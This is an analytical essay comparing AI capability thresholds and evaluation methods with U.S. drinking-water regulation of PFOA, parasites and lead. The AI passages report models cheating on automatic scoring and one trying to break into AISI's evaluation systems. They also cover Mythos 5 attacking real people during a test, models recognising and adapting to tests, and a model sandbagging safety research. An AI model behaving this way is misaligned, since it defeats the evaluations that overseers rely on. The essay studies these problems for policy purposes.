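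Larsen and colleagues share the concern and would like to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. But they argue that almost every way of slowing AI lets some potential progress build up. A limit can still be worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the faster progress later, and there may be no jump if developers lift the limit gradually. On balance they support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their support depends partly on a belief that AI development should slow down now, so a reader who doubts that has less reason to accept a measure with so many gaps.

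### Kaplan's alternative and composite indices

Kaplan favours sharing data on loss but would base decisions on three other measures. The first is a score for the finished model's general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second is a direct test of whether the model can evade safety monitoring, and the third is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results for unreleased models. According to oaoage, Anthropic describes its evidence as preliminary and says there is no firm science of alignment yet.

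The index would at least reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, so the index can compare models that took different tests, and success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one. The scale is relative, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Such scores are too imprecise to enforce a narrow limit. Epoch's data from late 2025 put GPT-5.1 at 150.25, with a range from 148.79 to 152.00, so nobody could tell whether it complied with a limit of 150. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*. For example, o3 would exceed a limit of 148 on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch's.

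A score for general ability also reflects skills that have little to do with danger. It could rise several points because a model improved at school mathematics, but hardly change when a model becomes much better at one kind of cyberattack.

### Comparison with a water measurement

The AI measures compare with the measurement of PFOA as follows, although applying the water criteria to them is an inference:

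| | PFOA in drinking water | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | EPA's two approved methods | Simple formulas, applied by each developer | None yet, because texts and tokens differ | A shared formula, but different tests |
| Reference material | Samples of known concentration | Records of chips and training runs | None yet | Two models that fix the scale |
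| Who measures | A certified laboratory | The developer | The developer | Epoch AI for public models, the developer for internal ones |
| Link to harm | Studies of people and animals | Indirect, and weaker as methods improve | Ability after pretraining only | General ability, dangerous or not |

Pretraining loss could meet the first two criteria as well as PFOA does. A standards body could keep a large private text, measure the loss per byte of a few openly available models on it, and ask each developer to reproduce those results before measuring its own model. The open models would serve the same purpose as EPA's known samples. A wrong result for an open model would mean an error in the developer's measuring equipment or code. But this check would not catch a developer that deliberately trained its own model to do badly on certain tokens. Chemists do not face that problem, because nobody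 can redesign the PFOA molecule to make a test under-report it.

Independent testing is harder to achieve. A water supplier can send a sample to a laboratory, but an AI company will not send its most valuable model to an outside tester without strict security. The tester would probably have to work on the company's premises, as Kaplan suggests for auditors.

No measurement standard can establish how the quantity it measures relates to harm. EPA had evidence linking PFOA to cancer in people before it set its limit. Pachocki's links between loss and ability, by contrast, are retrospective, and as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss does not reliably indicate even accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one,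 because changes in a model's confidence also affect perplexity.

These weaknesses matter less when a measure triggers testing than when it sets a ceiling. EPA uses rough readings of PFOA to schedule testing, and an AI regulator could likewise require outside evaluation whenever a developer's pretraining loss fell by a set amount. Misleading readings would lead to some unnecessary testing. That trigger alone would still have missed o3, so the regulator would also need one based on the operations used for reinforcement learning, which developers already have to count under SB 53.

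## What AI capability evaluations can and cannot measure

A regulator could use compute or pretraining loss to decide which models need an outside evaluation, but someone still has to run the evaluation and act on the result. An evaluation, like a mass spectrometer, has errors that its users need to understand. Some errors make a model look less dangerous than it is, while others make it look more dangerous and can lead a developer to pay for unnecessary safeguards.

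### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause harm, and how. If they are worried about a novice making a virus, they might assume that the novice mainly lacks knowledge and test whether the AI model can answer questions about laboratory methods. But if the novice's main problem is clumsy technique, the AI model could answer every question correctly and still be little help, so the evaluation would overestimate the risk. A threat model can also omit a route to harm. The evaluation would then underestimate the risk, and the later steps would not reveal the omission, however carefully evaluators carried them out.

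The next step is to choose tasks. METR times human experts on tasks of many lengths, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half of the time. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an early version of this test had only six samples that took people two to four hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. That is weak evidence of inability, since a model with a 30 percent chance of completing each task would still fail all six about 12 percent of the time. Most of the six came from cybersecurity contests, and according to the same critique, a developer could raise its model's score by training on such contests, which would bias the estimated time horizon upward.

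METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated rate of progress then rose from a factor of about 3.3 a year to about ten. Changing the task set can therefore alter the measured trend even if the models stay the same.

Any set of tasks also has a ceiling, above which strong models get similar scores and the results underestimate their capability. Suppose the longest tasks take an expert 16 hours and the best model's time horizon is two hours. Its successors would reach the ceiling in 21 months at the slower rate and about 11 months at the faster one. Tasks ten times as long would each take an expert about a month. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR researcher Joel Becker said evaluators may eventually lack the time to build and check such tasks between evaluations.

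Evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may give it better tools, more time or extra training. Weak elicitation underestimates what the model can do for an attacker, who may try harder than the testers did. For example, a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts looks nearly harmless if each tester tries once. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

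Automatic scoring often inflates results. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Undetected cheating also raises scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to catch cheating in its evaluations, but treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

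Scoring can also miss a danger. AISI once made a cyber evaluation impossible to solve by mistake. A score based only on the assigned task would have been zero, even though the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

Evaluators often interpret a score by comparing it with human performance. AI Engineer notes that METR's human testers are experts in the relevant field but have little context on the particular task. Someone who worked on the same project every day would probably finish sooner, so METR may overestimate how long the work takes in practice, which would bias the time horizon upward.

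Finally, the evaluators need a rule for turning the score into a decision. The score varies from run to run because AI models do not give the same answer every time. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent, 20 runs will usually produce a score between 28 and 72 percent. More runs of the same tasks reduce this variation but do not correct for a poor choice of tasks.

The rule also has to specify how to treat a model when test results are too uncertain to show whether it exceeds the threshold. If a model fails all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a success. A developer that restricts a model only once the results clearly exceed the threshold will tend to release some models that are over it, while requiring proof that a model is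 below the threshold will tend to restrict some that are safe.

### When a model recognises the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The finding does not show that this changed the model's behavior.

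*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's investigation of how far a model's awareness of being tested influenced its behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored that influence. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

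An evaluation could be almost useless if a model behaves even slightly differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model sabotages 5 percent of tasks when it thinks they are real and none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, evaluators will see sabotage in only 0.2 percent of runs. These sabotage rates are invented, and a model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily act on it.

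Evaluation awareness can also make the result too high, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI evaluation. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

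A model may also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), AISI's position at the end of 2025 was that models could sometimes sandbag if prompted to but had not been seen to do so spontaneously. That position is out of date, because in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

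More realistic tests may help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Evaluators could also estimate the bias by comparing a model's results on the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. This would work only if the model did not recognise the disguised version as a test.

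### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Most biology evaluations test the AI model by itself, so evaluators have to guess how much it would help a person. To measure this help directly, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The tasks modelled the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent adjudicators judged the results.

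Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial avoids several errors that affect ordinary evaluations. It tests whether a model's answers help novices instead of assuming that correct answers do, and its human baseline is sound because the comparison group did the same tasks under the same conditions. The result is good evidence that benchmark scores can exaggerate how much a model helps a novice.

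However, the trial could not have reliably detected the kind of increase that a threshold might forbid. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, AI would have to more than triple that rate, to about 22 percent, for a trial of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A trial with the same chance of detecting a doubling would have needed roughly 620 participants.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a project had five independent stages, a multiple of 1.4 at each stage would raise the overall chance of success more than fivefold, while a multiple of 0.74 would cut it by nearly four-fifths. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether a model exceeds a limit on added risk. It also covers models from mid-2025 and probably understates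 what current models can do.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research led to a public disagreement over whether the company had crossed it. One way to meet the threshold is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, as Zinner explains, is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the baseline rate of progress in AI capabilities. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

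Anthropic's early evidence was poor. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

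In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

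Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's follow-up investigation, in which a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment and did not test the unreleased models itself.

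METR's main measure was the rise in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public evidence includes these figures:

| Evidence | Pace of progress relative to the earlier rate |
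|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

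The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the figures may not apply to messier work. News reports could not easily convey these limits. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

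The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an earlier average, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. Suppose the index rose by 12 points a year on average, by 15 in the best earlier period, and by 24 now. The current pace is twice the average but only 1.6 times the earlier best.

The policy also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, a figure it called subjective. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 rather than 2. A doubled pace may therefore not be enough to meet the threshold.

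Informal polls of Anthropic's staff seem to point to a much larger effect. Staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that such a large figure could be consistent with a doubling of the overall rate of progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute, which had not grown faster, so research methods would need to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour would need a tenfold speed-up. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter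 equally, which nobody has established for AI research.

On 2 November, Anthropic warned in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed it by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. The next day, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

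In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its published account of the model's tests, Anthropic stated on 9 November that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

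These two statements are consistent because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. But the difference would matter in law. If a regulator imposed duties on any model above the threshold, Anthropic could have released Mythos 5.2 without meeting those duties. If the duties applied to any company above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to comply from 10 November. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify what it applies to, as well as the baseline, the index and the degree of certainty required.

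A good reason to let a forecast count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. EPA can wait for a year of drinking-water results because the PFOA in a well rarely doubles in that time, but an AI regulator who waits that long may not learn that a model has crossed the threshold until several models later.

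Outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic argued that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern if faster progress is the danger. The company also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

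Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. For now, anyone without the full report has to rely largely on trust to judge whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

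### Expert judgement or an uncertain number

One response is that a threshold like this should not depend on a number. Experts who have read the internal data and interviewed the researchers can consider evidence that no index includes, as METR's team did when it relied on more than the 1.9 figure. A number can also give false confidence. If a law set the limit at 2, Anthropic could have chosen the analysis that gave 1.4 and reported being comfortably below it. One favourable calculation would be less likely to satisfy experts who judged all the evidence.

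Judgement also worked better than the available number in METR's review of the February risk report. That number, a survey result, was nearly useless, but the reviewers reached a conclusion from other evidence. A rule based only on the survey might have led them to the same conclusion for a bad reason.

Unexplained judgement is harder to correct than a bad number. METR could identify the miscounted answer because the survey had answers to count. If a company only announces that a capability is "not significant", critics have nothing comparable to recalculate. Experts also disagree, as METR's own team did about the doubling, and a company that picks its reviewers can pick ones who share its view. A published range of 1.1 to 2.9 at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

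The reply is stronger where a rule must be enforced, because a company needs to know in advance what it would be penalised for. But the critics are right that no current estimate of research acceleration is precise enough for a limit of exactly 2. A regulator could combine the approaches by asking several experts to each write down the probability that a company had crossed the threshold before they discussed the case. It could then act if the median exceeded, say, 20 percent. These probabilities are still judgements, but the regulator can publish them without revealing trade secrets and later check whether the experts were well calibrated.

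### What an interlaboratory study would need

AI evaluations most resemble a water test when success is unambiguous and the test is easy to repeat. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, evaluators can check whether a program broke into a test computer, and they can run the test thousands of times. Randomised trials with people give the most direct evidence of harm but are slow and expensive. Evaluations of a model's tendencies least resemble a water test because they are the most affected if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

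Even for cyber tests, nobody has established how closely independent evaluators would agree. To set its quantitation levels for PFAS, EPA relied on studies in which many laboratories measured known samples. Evaluators could do something similar with AI, although this is an inference from the water programme. Suppose five laboratories each ran the same model 100 times on the same kind of task and reported success rates of 22, 35, 41, 48 and 64 percent. Chance alone would typically move each result by about 5 points, but these results have a standard deviation of nearly 16, so most of the variation would come from differences in how the laboratories worked. With a legal limit of 40 percent, the model would pass at two laboratories and fail at three.

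To find out why laboratories' results disagree, the organisers would need two rounds of testing. In the first, every laboratory would use the same version of the model, tools, instructions, time allowance and scoring rules. Any remaining disagreement beyond chance would point to faults in the method or in how the laboratories followed it. In the second, each laboratory would elicit the model's abilities in its own way. If one obtained a much higher score without cheating, the others had probably underestimated the model.

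The study would also need an equivalent of a water sample with a known concentration. The organisers could train a model to perform a harmless but difficult task only when it receives a password, then withhold the password from the laboratories. They would know the model's true ability and could count how many laboratories found it. If a laboratory missed it, that would be a good reason not to rely on that laboratory's reassuring results. A laboratory that found it might still miss sandbagging that nobody had trained into a model, because the model might hide its ability in a different way.

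AISI has laid some of the groundwork by releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations and agreeing with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and collaborate on best practices. Sharing the tasks themselves is riskier, because tasks sent to many laboratories could leak into the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Water testing doesn't have this problem, since a sample is useless after the test. The organisers would therefore need new tasks for each round of AI evaluations, and would have to time people on them to check that they were as hard as the old ones.

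## Required treatment for contaminants that cannot be measured

Drinking-water regulators have long faced hazards that no affordable test can rule out. Under section 1412(b)(7)(A) of the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA may require a treatment technique instead of a legal limit if the agency finds that it is "not economically or technologically feasible to ascertain the level of the contaminant". EPA must then identify treatments that would prevent known or anticipated harm to health "to the extent feasible".

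A treatment technique leaves utilities less freedom than a legal limit does. When EPA sets a limit, it must list technologies that can meet it, but it cannot require utilities to use them. Under a treatment technique, a utility must use a method that the rule allows, unless EPA grants a variance for an alternative that works at least as well.

EPA's *Reviewing Treatment Methods for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards* lists eleven contaminants and indicators that the agency regulates in this way. Most concern microbes. The others are lead and copper, which dissolve from pipes, and two impurities in water-treatment chemicals.

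### Parasites too rare to count

*Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium* are microscopic parasites that cause diarrhoea and reach rivers and lakes in human and animal faeces. Swallowing even one can cause an infection, and EPA's health goal for both is zero.

Suppose a river contains 0.5 *Cryptosporidium* parasites per litre, and a treatment plant removes or kills 99.99 percent of them. The treated water contains one parasite in every 20,000 litres. A technician who examined one 10-litre sample a day would find a parasite in about one of every 2,000 samples, or once every five and a half years.

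This water could still make people ill. If a million residents each drank a litre a day, together they would swallow about 18,000 parasites a year. If each parasite had a 5 percent chance of causing an infection (an invented figure), about 900 people would be infected. Daily samples would also not give useful warning of a breakdown. If the plant let through ten times as many parasites for a week, there would be less than a 4 percent chance of finding any in the seven samples.

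EPA has utilities count parasites in the river, where there are enough to find, and then requires a known amount of treatment. The concentration at the tap is calculated rather than measured.

### Log removal credits

Engineers express a treatment's performance in powers of ten. A 1-log treatment lets through one parasite in 10, a 2-log treatment one in 100, and a 3-log treatment one in 1,000. A 2-log treatment followed by a 1-log treatment gives a total of 3-log.

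EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminants* says that utilities using surface water must remove or inactivate at least 99.9% (3-log) of *Giardia* and 99.99% (4-log) of viruses. These requirements date from the Surface Water Treatment Rule of 1989. Utilities must disinfect the water, and must also filter it unless they meet strict criteria for avoiding filtration.

A utility earns credit towards the total for each treatment step. In a conventional plant, operators add a chemical that makes particles clump together, let the clumps settle, and pass the water through a filter. Under EPA's guidance, a well-run plant of this type receives credit for 2.5-log removal of *Giardia* and 2-log removal of viruses. Disinfection must supply the remaining 0.5-log for *Giardia* and 2-log for viruses.

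Disinfection credit depends on the disinfectant's concentration multiplied by the contact time. Chlorine at 1 milligram per litre for 20 minutes gives a value of 20, as does 2 milligrams per litre for 10 minutes. At 10°C and a neutral pH, chlorine needs a value of about 19 to achieve 0.5-log inactivation of *Giardia* and about 112 to achieve 3-log. Viruses are easier to kill, and a value of 6 achieves 4-log inactivation. Colder water requires higher values.

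The utility has to use the contact time that 90 percent of the water exceeds, rather than the average, because some water moves through the tank faster than the rest. If water spends an hour in the tank on average but a tenth of it leaves within 20 minutes, the utility can claim only 20 minutes. Operators can track chlorine, temperature, pH and flow all day, so they can calculate the credit without having to detect parasites.

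In 1989, EPA aimed to keep *Giardia* infections from drinking water below one per 10,000 people a year, an explicit risk threshold of the kind AI companies have mostly avoided. Experiments in which volunteers swallowed *Giardia* suggest that one cyst, the parasite's infectious form, has about a 2 percent chance of causing an infection. At that rate, people could swallow an average of no more than 0.005 cysts a year if the target is to be met. For someone who drinks 2 litres a day, that is one cyst in about 146,000 litres.

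3-log treatment achieves the target only if the untreated water contains fewer than about 0.7 cysts per 100 litres. EPA's guidance recommended more treatment for dirtier sources, but the binding minimum was 3-log for all sources. A utility on a polluted river could therefore comply while exposing its customers to a much higher risk than EPA had aimed for.

### The Milwaukee outbreak

The 1989 rule did not set a removal requirement for *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine barely affects at the doses utilities use. In spring 1993 the parasite passed through one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants. Mac Kenzie and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1994) estimated that 403,000 people had watery diarrhoea as a result. A later review of death certificates linked the outbreak to more than 50 deaths, mostly among people with AIDS.

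The plant's turbidity readings had been a warning. Turbidity is the cloudiness of water, measured by how much light its particles scatter. The turbidity of the treated water had been about 0.25 units or below earlier in the year, but it reached 1.7 units on 28 and 30 March. The city closed the plant on 9 April.

Those peaks did not break the federal limit then in force, which was a monthly average of 1 unit. Tighter limits under the 1989 rule were due to take effect that June. The operators also took readings only every eight hours and were not using the continuous monitors on the plant's filters.

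In 1998 EPA added a 2-log requirement for *Cryptosporidium* and tightened the turbidity limits. A plant with conventional filters must now keep at least 95 percent of each month's readings at or below 0.3 units, and no reading may exceed 1 unit. Utilities also have to monitor each filter continuously and record a reading every 15 minutes, because checking only the combined water could miss a broken filter. If nine filters produce water at 0.1 units and the tenth produces water at 1.0, the mixture is at 0.19, which is within the 0.3 limit.

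EPA uses turbidity mainly to check whether a filter is working, because a filter that starts to let clay through may also be letting parasites through. Turbidity is a much poorer measure of how many parasites are in the water, since cloudy water may contain only harmless clay and clear water may still contain a few parasites. EPA relies on other evidence to decide how much filtration a source needs.

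### Matching treatment to the source

EPA dealt with dirtier sources in a further rule in 2006. Larger utilities had to test their untreated water for *Cryptosporidium* every month for two years, in samples of at least 10 litres. The average determined which of four categories, called bins, each plant belonged to. These are the requirements for a plant with conventional filtration, with the concentration that would remain if the source were at the top of its bin:

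| Average in untreated water (parasites per litre) | Total treatment required | Treated water at the top of the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.075 | 3-log | One parasite in 13,000 litres |
| 0.075 to below 1.0 | 4-log | One in 10,000 litres |
| 1.0 to below 3.0 | 5-log | One in 33,000 litres |
| 3.0 or more | 5.5-log | No upper end |

The bins keep parasite levels in treated water within a fairly narrow range even though the sources differ greatly. But like any threshold, they create abrupt steps. A source at 0.076 parasites per litre needs ten times as much removal as one at 0.074, and sampling can't tell the two apart. At 0.075 per litre, 24 samples of 10 litres would contain about 18 parasites, and chance would often move that number up or down by four. The laboratory method also misses many of the parasites present. Whether a utility near the threshold has to build extra treatment may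 therefore depend on luck.

The river in the earlier example, at 0.5 parasites per litre, falls in the second bin and needs 4-log treatment. With the invented 5 percent chance of infection per parasite, each resident's yearly risk would be about 9 in 10,000, or nine times the target EPA had used for *Giardia*. Meeting that target would take nearly 5-log treatment. If the chance per parasite were 1 percent, the yearly risk would be about 2 in 10,000. Uncertainty about the parasite's infectiousness therefore matters about as much as the choice of bin.

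Utilities that need more treatment can choose from a list of options with assigned credits. They can add ultraviolet light, ozone or membranes, draw water through a riverbank, or get a 0.5-log credit for running their existing filters especially well.

### Impurities in treatment chemicals

Some utilities add polymers made from acrylamide, a probable carcinogen, to make particles in the water clump together. A little unreacted acrylamide remains in the polymer and ends up in the water. Epichlorohydrin, which manufacturers use to make other treatment chemicals, gets into the water the same way. EPA's health goal for both is zero.

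EPA does not ask utilities to look for either substance at the tap. It limits how impure the product may be and how much of it a utility may add:

maximum concentration in water = share of impurity in the product × dose of the product

For acrylamide, EPA allows an impurity of 0.05 percent at a dose of 1 milligram per litre, or 0.5 micrograms per litre. For epichlorohydrin, it allows 0.01 percent at 20 milligrams per litre, or 2 micrograms per litre. The limit applies to the product of the two numbers, so a utility that buys a polymer with half as much acrylamide may use twice the dose.

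The calculation cautiously assumes that all of the impurity stays in the water. But it relies on each utility certifying to the state that it complies, using a certificate from the manufacturer or a third party. It also covers only the treatment chemicals that the utility adds, not discharge from chemical factories, which EPA lists as another source of epichlorohydrin.

The European Union uses the same kind of calculation but sets the result at 0.1 micrograms per litre for both substances, five times stricter than the American figure for acrylamide and twenty times stricter for epichlorohydrin. The method can therefore support very different levels of protection, depending on the number regulators choose.

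### Why lead has an action level

Lead is an odd candidate for a treatment technique because laboratories can measure it cheaply. EPA had a limit of 50 parts per billion from 1975, according to Newburgh Clean Water Project's *Initial Opening Brief of Petitioners* (2022), filed by community and environmental groups that sued EPA over a later version of the lead rule.

Most of the lead gets into the water after it has left the treatment plant. It comes from solder, taps and lead service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the main under the street. According to Case Briefs Co's summary of *American Water Works Association v. EPA*, the amount that dissolves depends on the age of the plumbing, the temperature, the other chemicals in the water and how long the water has been standing. Even consecutive samples from one tap can differ a great deal. A single limit at the tap would have made utilities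 liable for plumbing their customers owned.

In 1991 EPA chose corrosion control instead. A utility makes its water less corrosive, for example by raising the pH or adding a phosphate that forms a protective layer inside the pipes. It then tests a limited number of homes, no more than 100 even in the largest cities. If more than 10 percent of the samples exceed an action level of 15 parts per billion, the utility must take further steps.

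EPA chose 15 because it thought corrosion control could achieve that level, not because water at 15 was safe. The health goal for lead is zero. The rule also ignores how high the worst tenth of samples are, as two invented cities show:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Results from 100 homes (parts per billion) | 89 homes at 3, 11 homes at 16 | 90 homes at 14, 10 homes at 200 |
| 90th percentile | 16 | 14 |
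| Average | 4.4 | 32.6 |
| Result | Must take further steps | No further steps |

The action level is a trigger, so City A would break the law only if it failed to take the required steps after exceeding it. The first step is to install or improve corrosion control. A city that still exceeded 15 parts per billion after that had to start replacing its lead service lines at 7 percent a year. At that rate, replacing all of them would take more than 14 years.

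In practice it could replace far fewer. The 1991 rule counted a line as replaced if the utility removed only the section it owned, or if a sample from the line tested at or below 15. A city could also stop replacing lines once its results had been below the action level for a year. Within days of the rule's announcement, Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired the House health subcommittee, told EPA that it would leave millions of children exposed to lead (Education Week, *New Federal Rules on Lead in Water Fail To Protect Consumers*, 1991).

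### The 1994 ruling and the argument that it is out of date

The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's choice of a treatment technique in 1994. According to ELR's *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), the judges found no clear sign that Congress wanted a legal limit for every contaminant that laboratories can measure at a reasonable cost. They also accepted that one national number for lead would not suit every system. This is a generous reading of the Act, which refers only to whether it is feasible to find out the level of a contaminant.

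The court also struck down EPA's broad definition of a utility's "control" over service lines, which included lines on private property, because EPA had not warned anyone that it would adopt an unusual definition. The court told EPA to explain better why it had exempted systems that serve mainly passing visitors, such as those at rest stops.

Newburgh Clean Water Project argued in 2022 that the reasons behind the ruling no longer held. In 1991 most of the lead came from household plumbing, which utilities do not control, and fittings could be up to 8 percent lead. Congress has since cut that maximum to 0.25 percent, and service lines have become the main source. EPA had also feared that a strict limit would push utilities towards treatments that removed lead but increased other contaminants. In 1996 Congress gave EPA the power to relax a limit to avoid that problem. EPA replied that its original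 reasons still applied.

The groups made the stronger argument about other contaminants, since the 1996 amendment addresses that issue directly. Their argument about control is less complete, because many houses still have older taps and solder, and a homeowner may own part of the service line. EPA does set limits for chloroform and related by-products, whose concentrations also change as water moves through the pipes, but utilities can influence those concentrations much more easily than they can replace a customer's tap.

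### The 2024 lead rule

EPA kept the treatment technique when it rewrote the rule in October 2024, but replacing lead service lines, the most important step, no longer depends on test results. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) requires utilities to replace every lead line under their control within ten years of November 2027, when they must begin complying. The rule also lowers the action level from 15 to 10 parts per billion.

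EPA said it made the change because, after more than 30 years, it had concluded that making replacement depend on tap samples was not enough to protect health. In houses with a lead service line, the line contributes an average of 50 to 75 percent of the lead at the tap, and it can release lead even when the utility meets the action level.

At homes with lead lines, utilities must now test the first and fifth litres from the tap and use the higher result. The first litre has mostly been standing in the household plumbing, while the fifth is more likely to have been in the service line. A utility that tested only the first litre could miss the largest source of lead.

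EPA estimated the yearly costs at $1.47 billion to $1.95 billion and the quantified benefits at $13.49 billion to $25.14 billion. Even the lowest benefit estimate is about seven times the highest cost estimate. But for arsenic, the benefits of the limit EPA chose were close to its costs.

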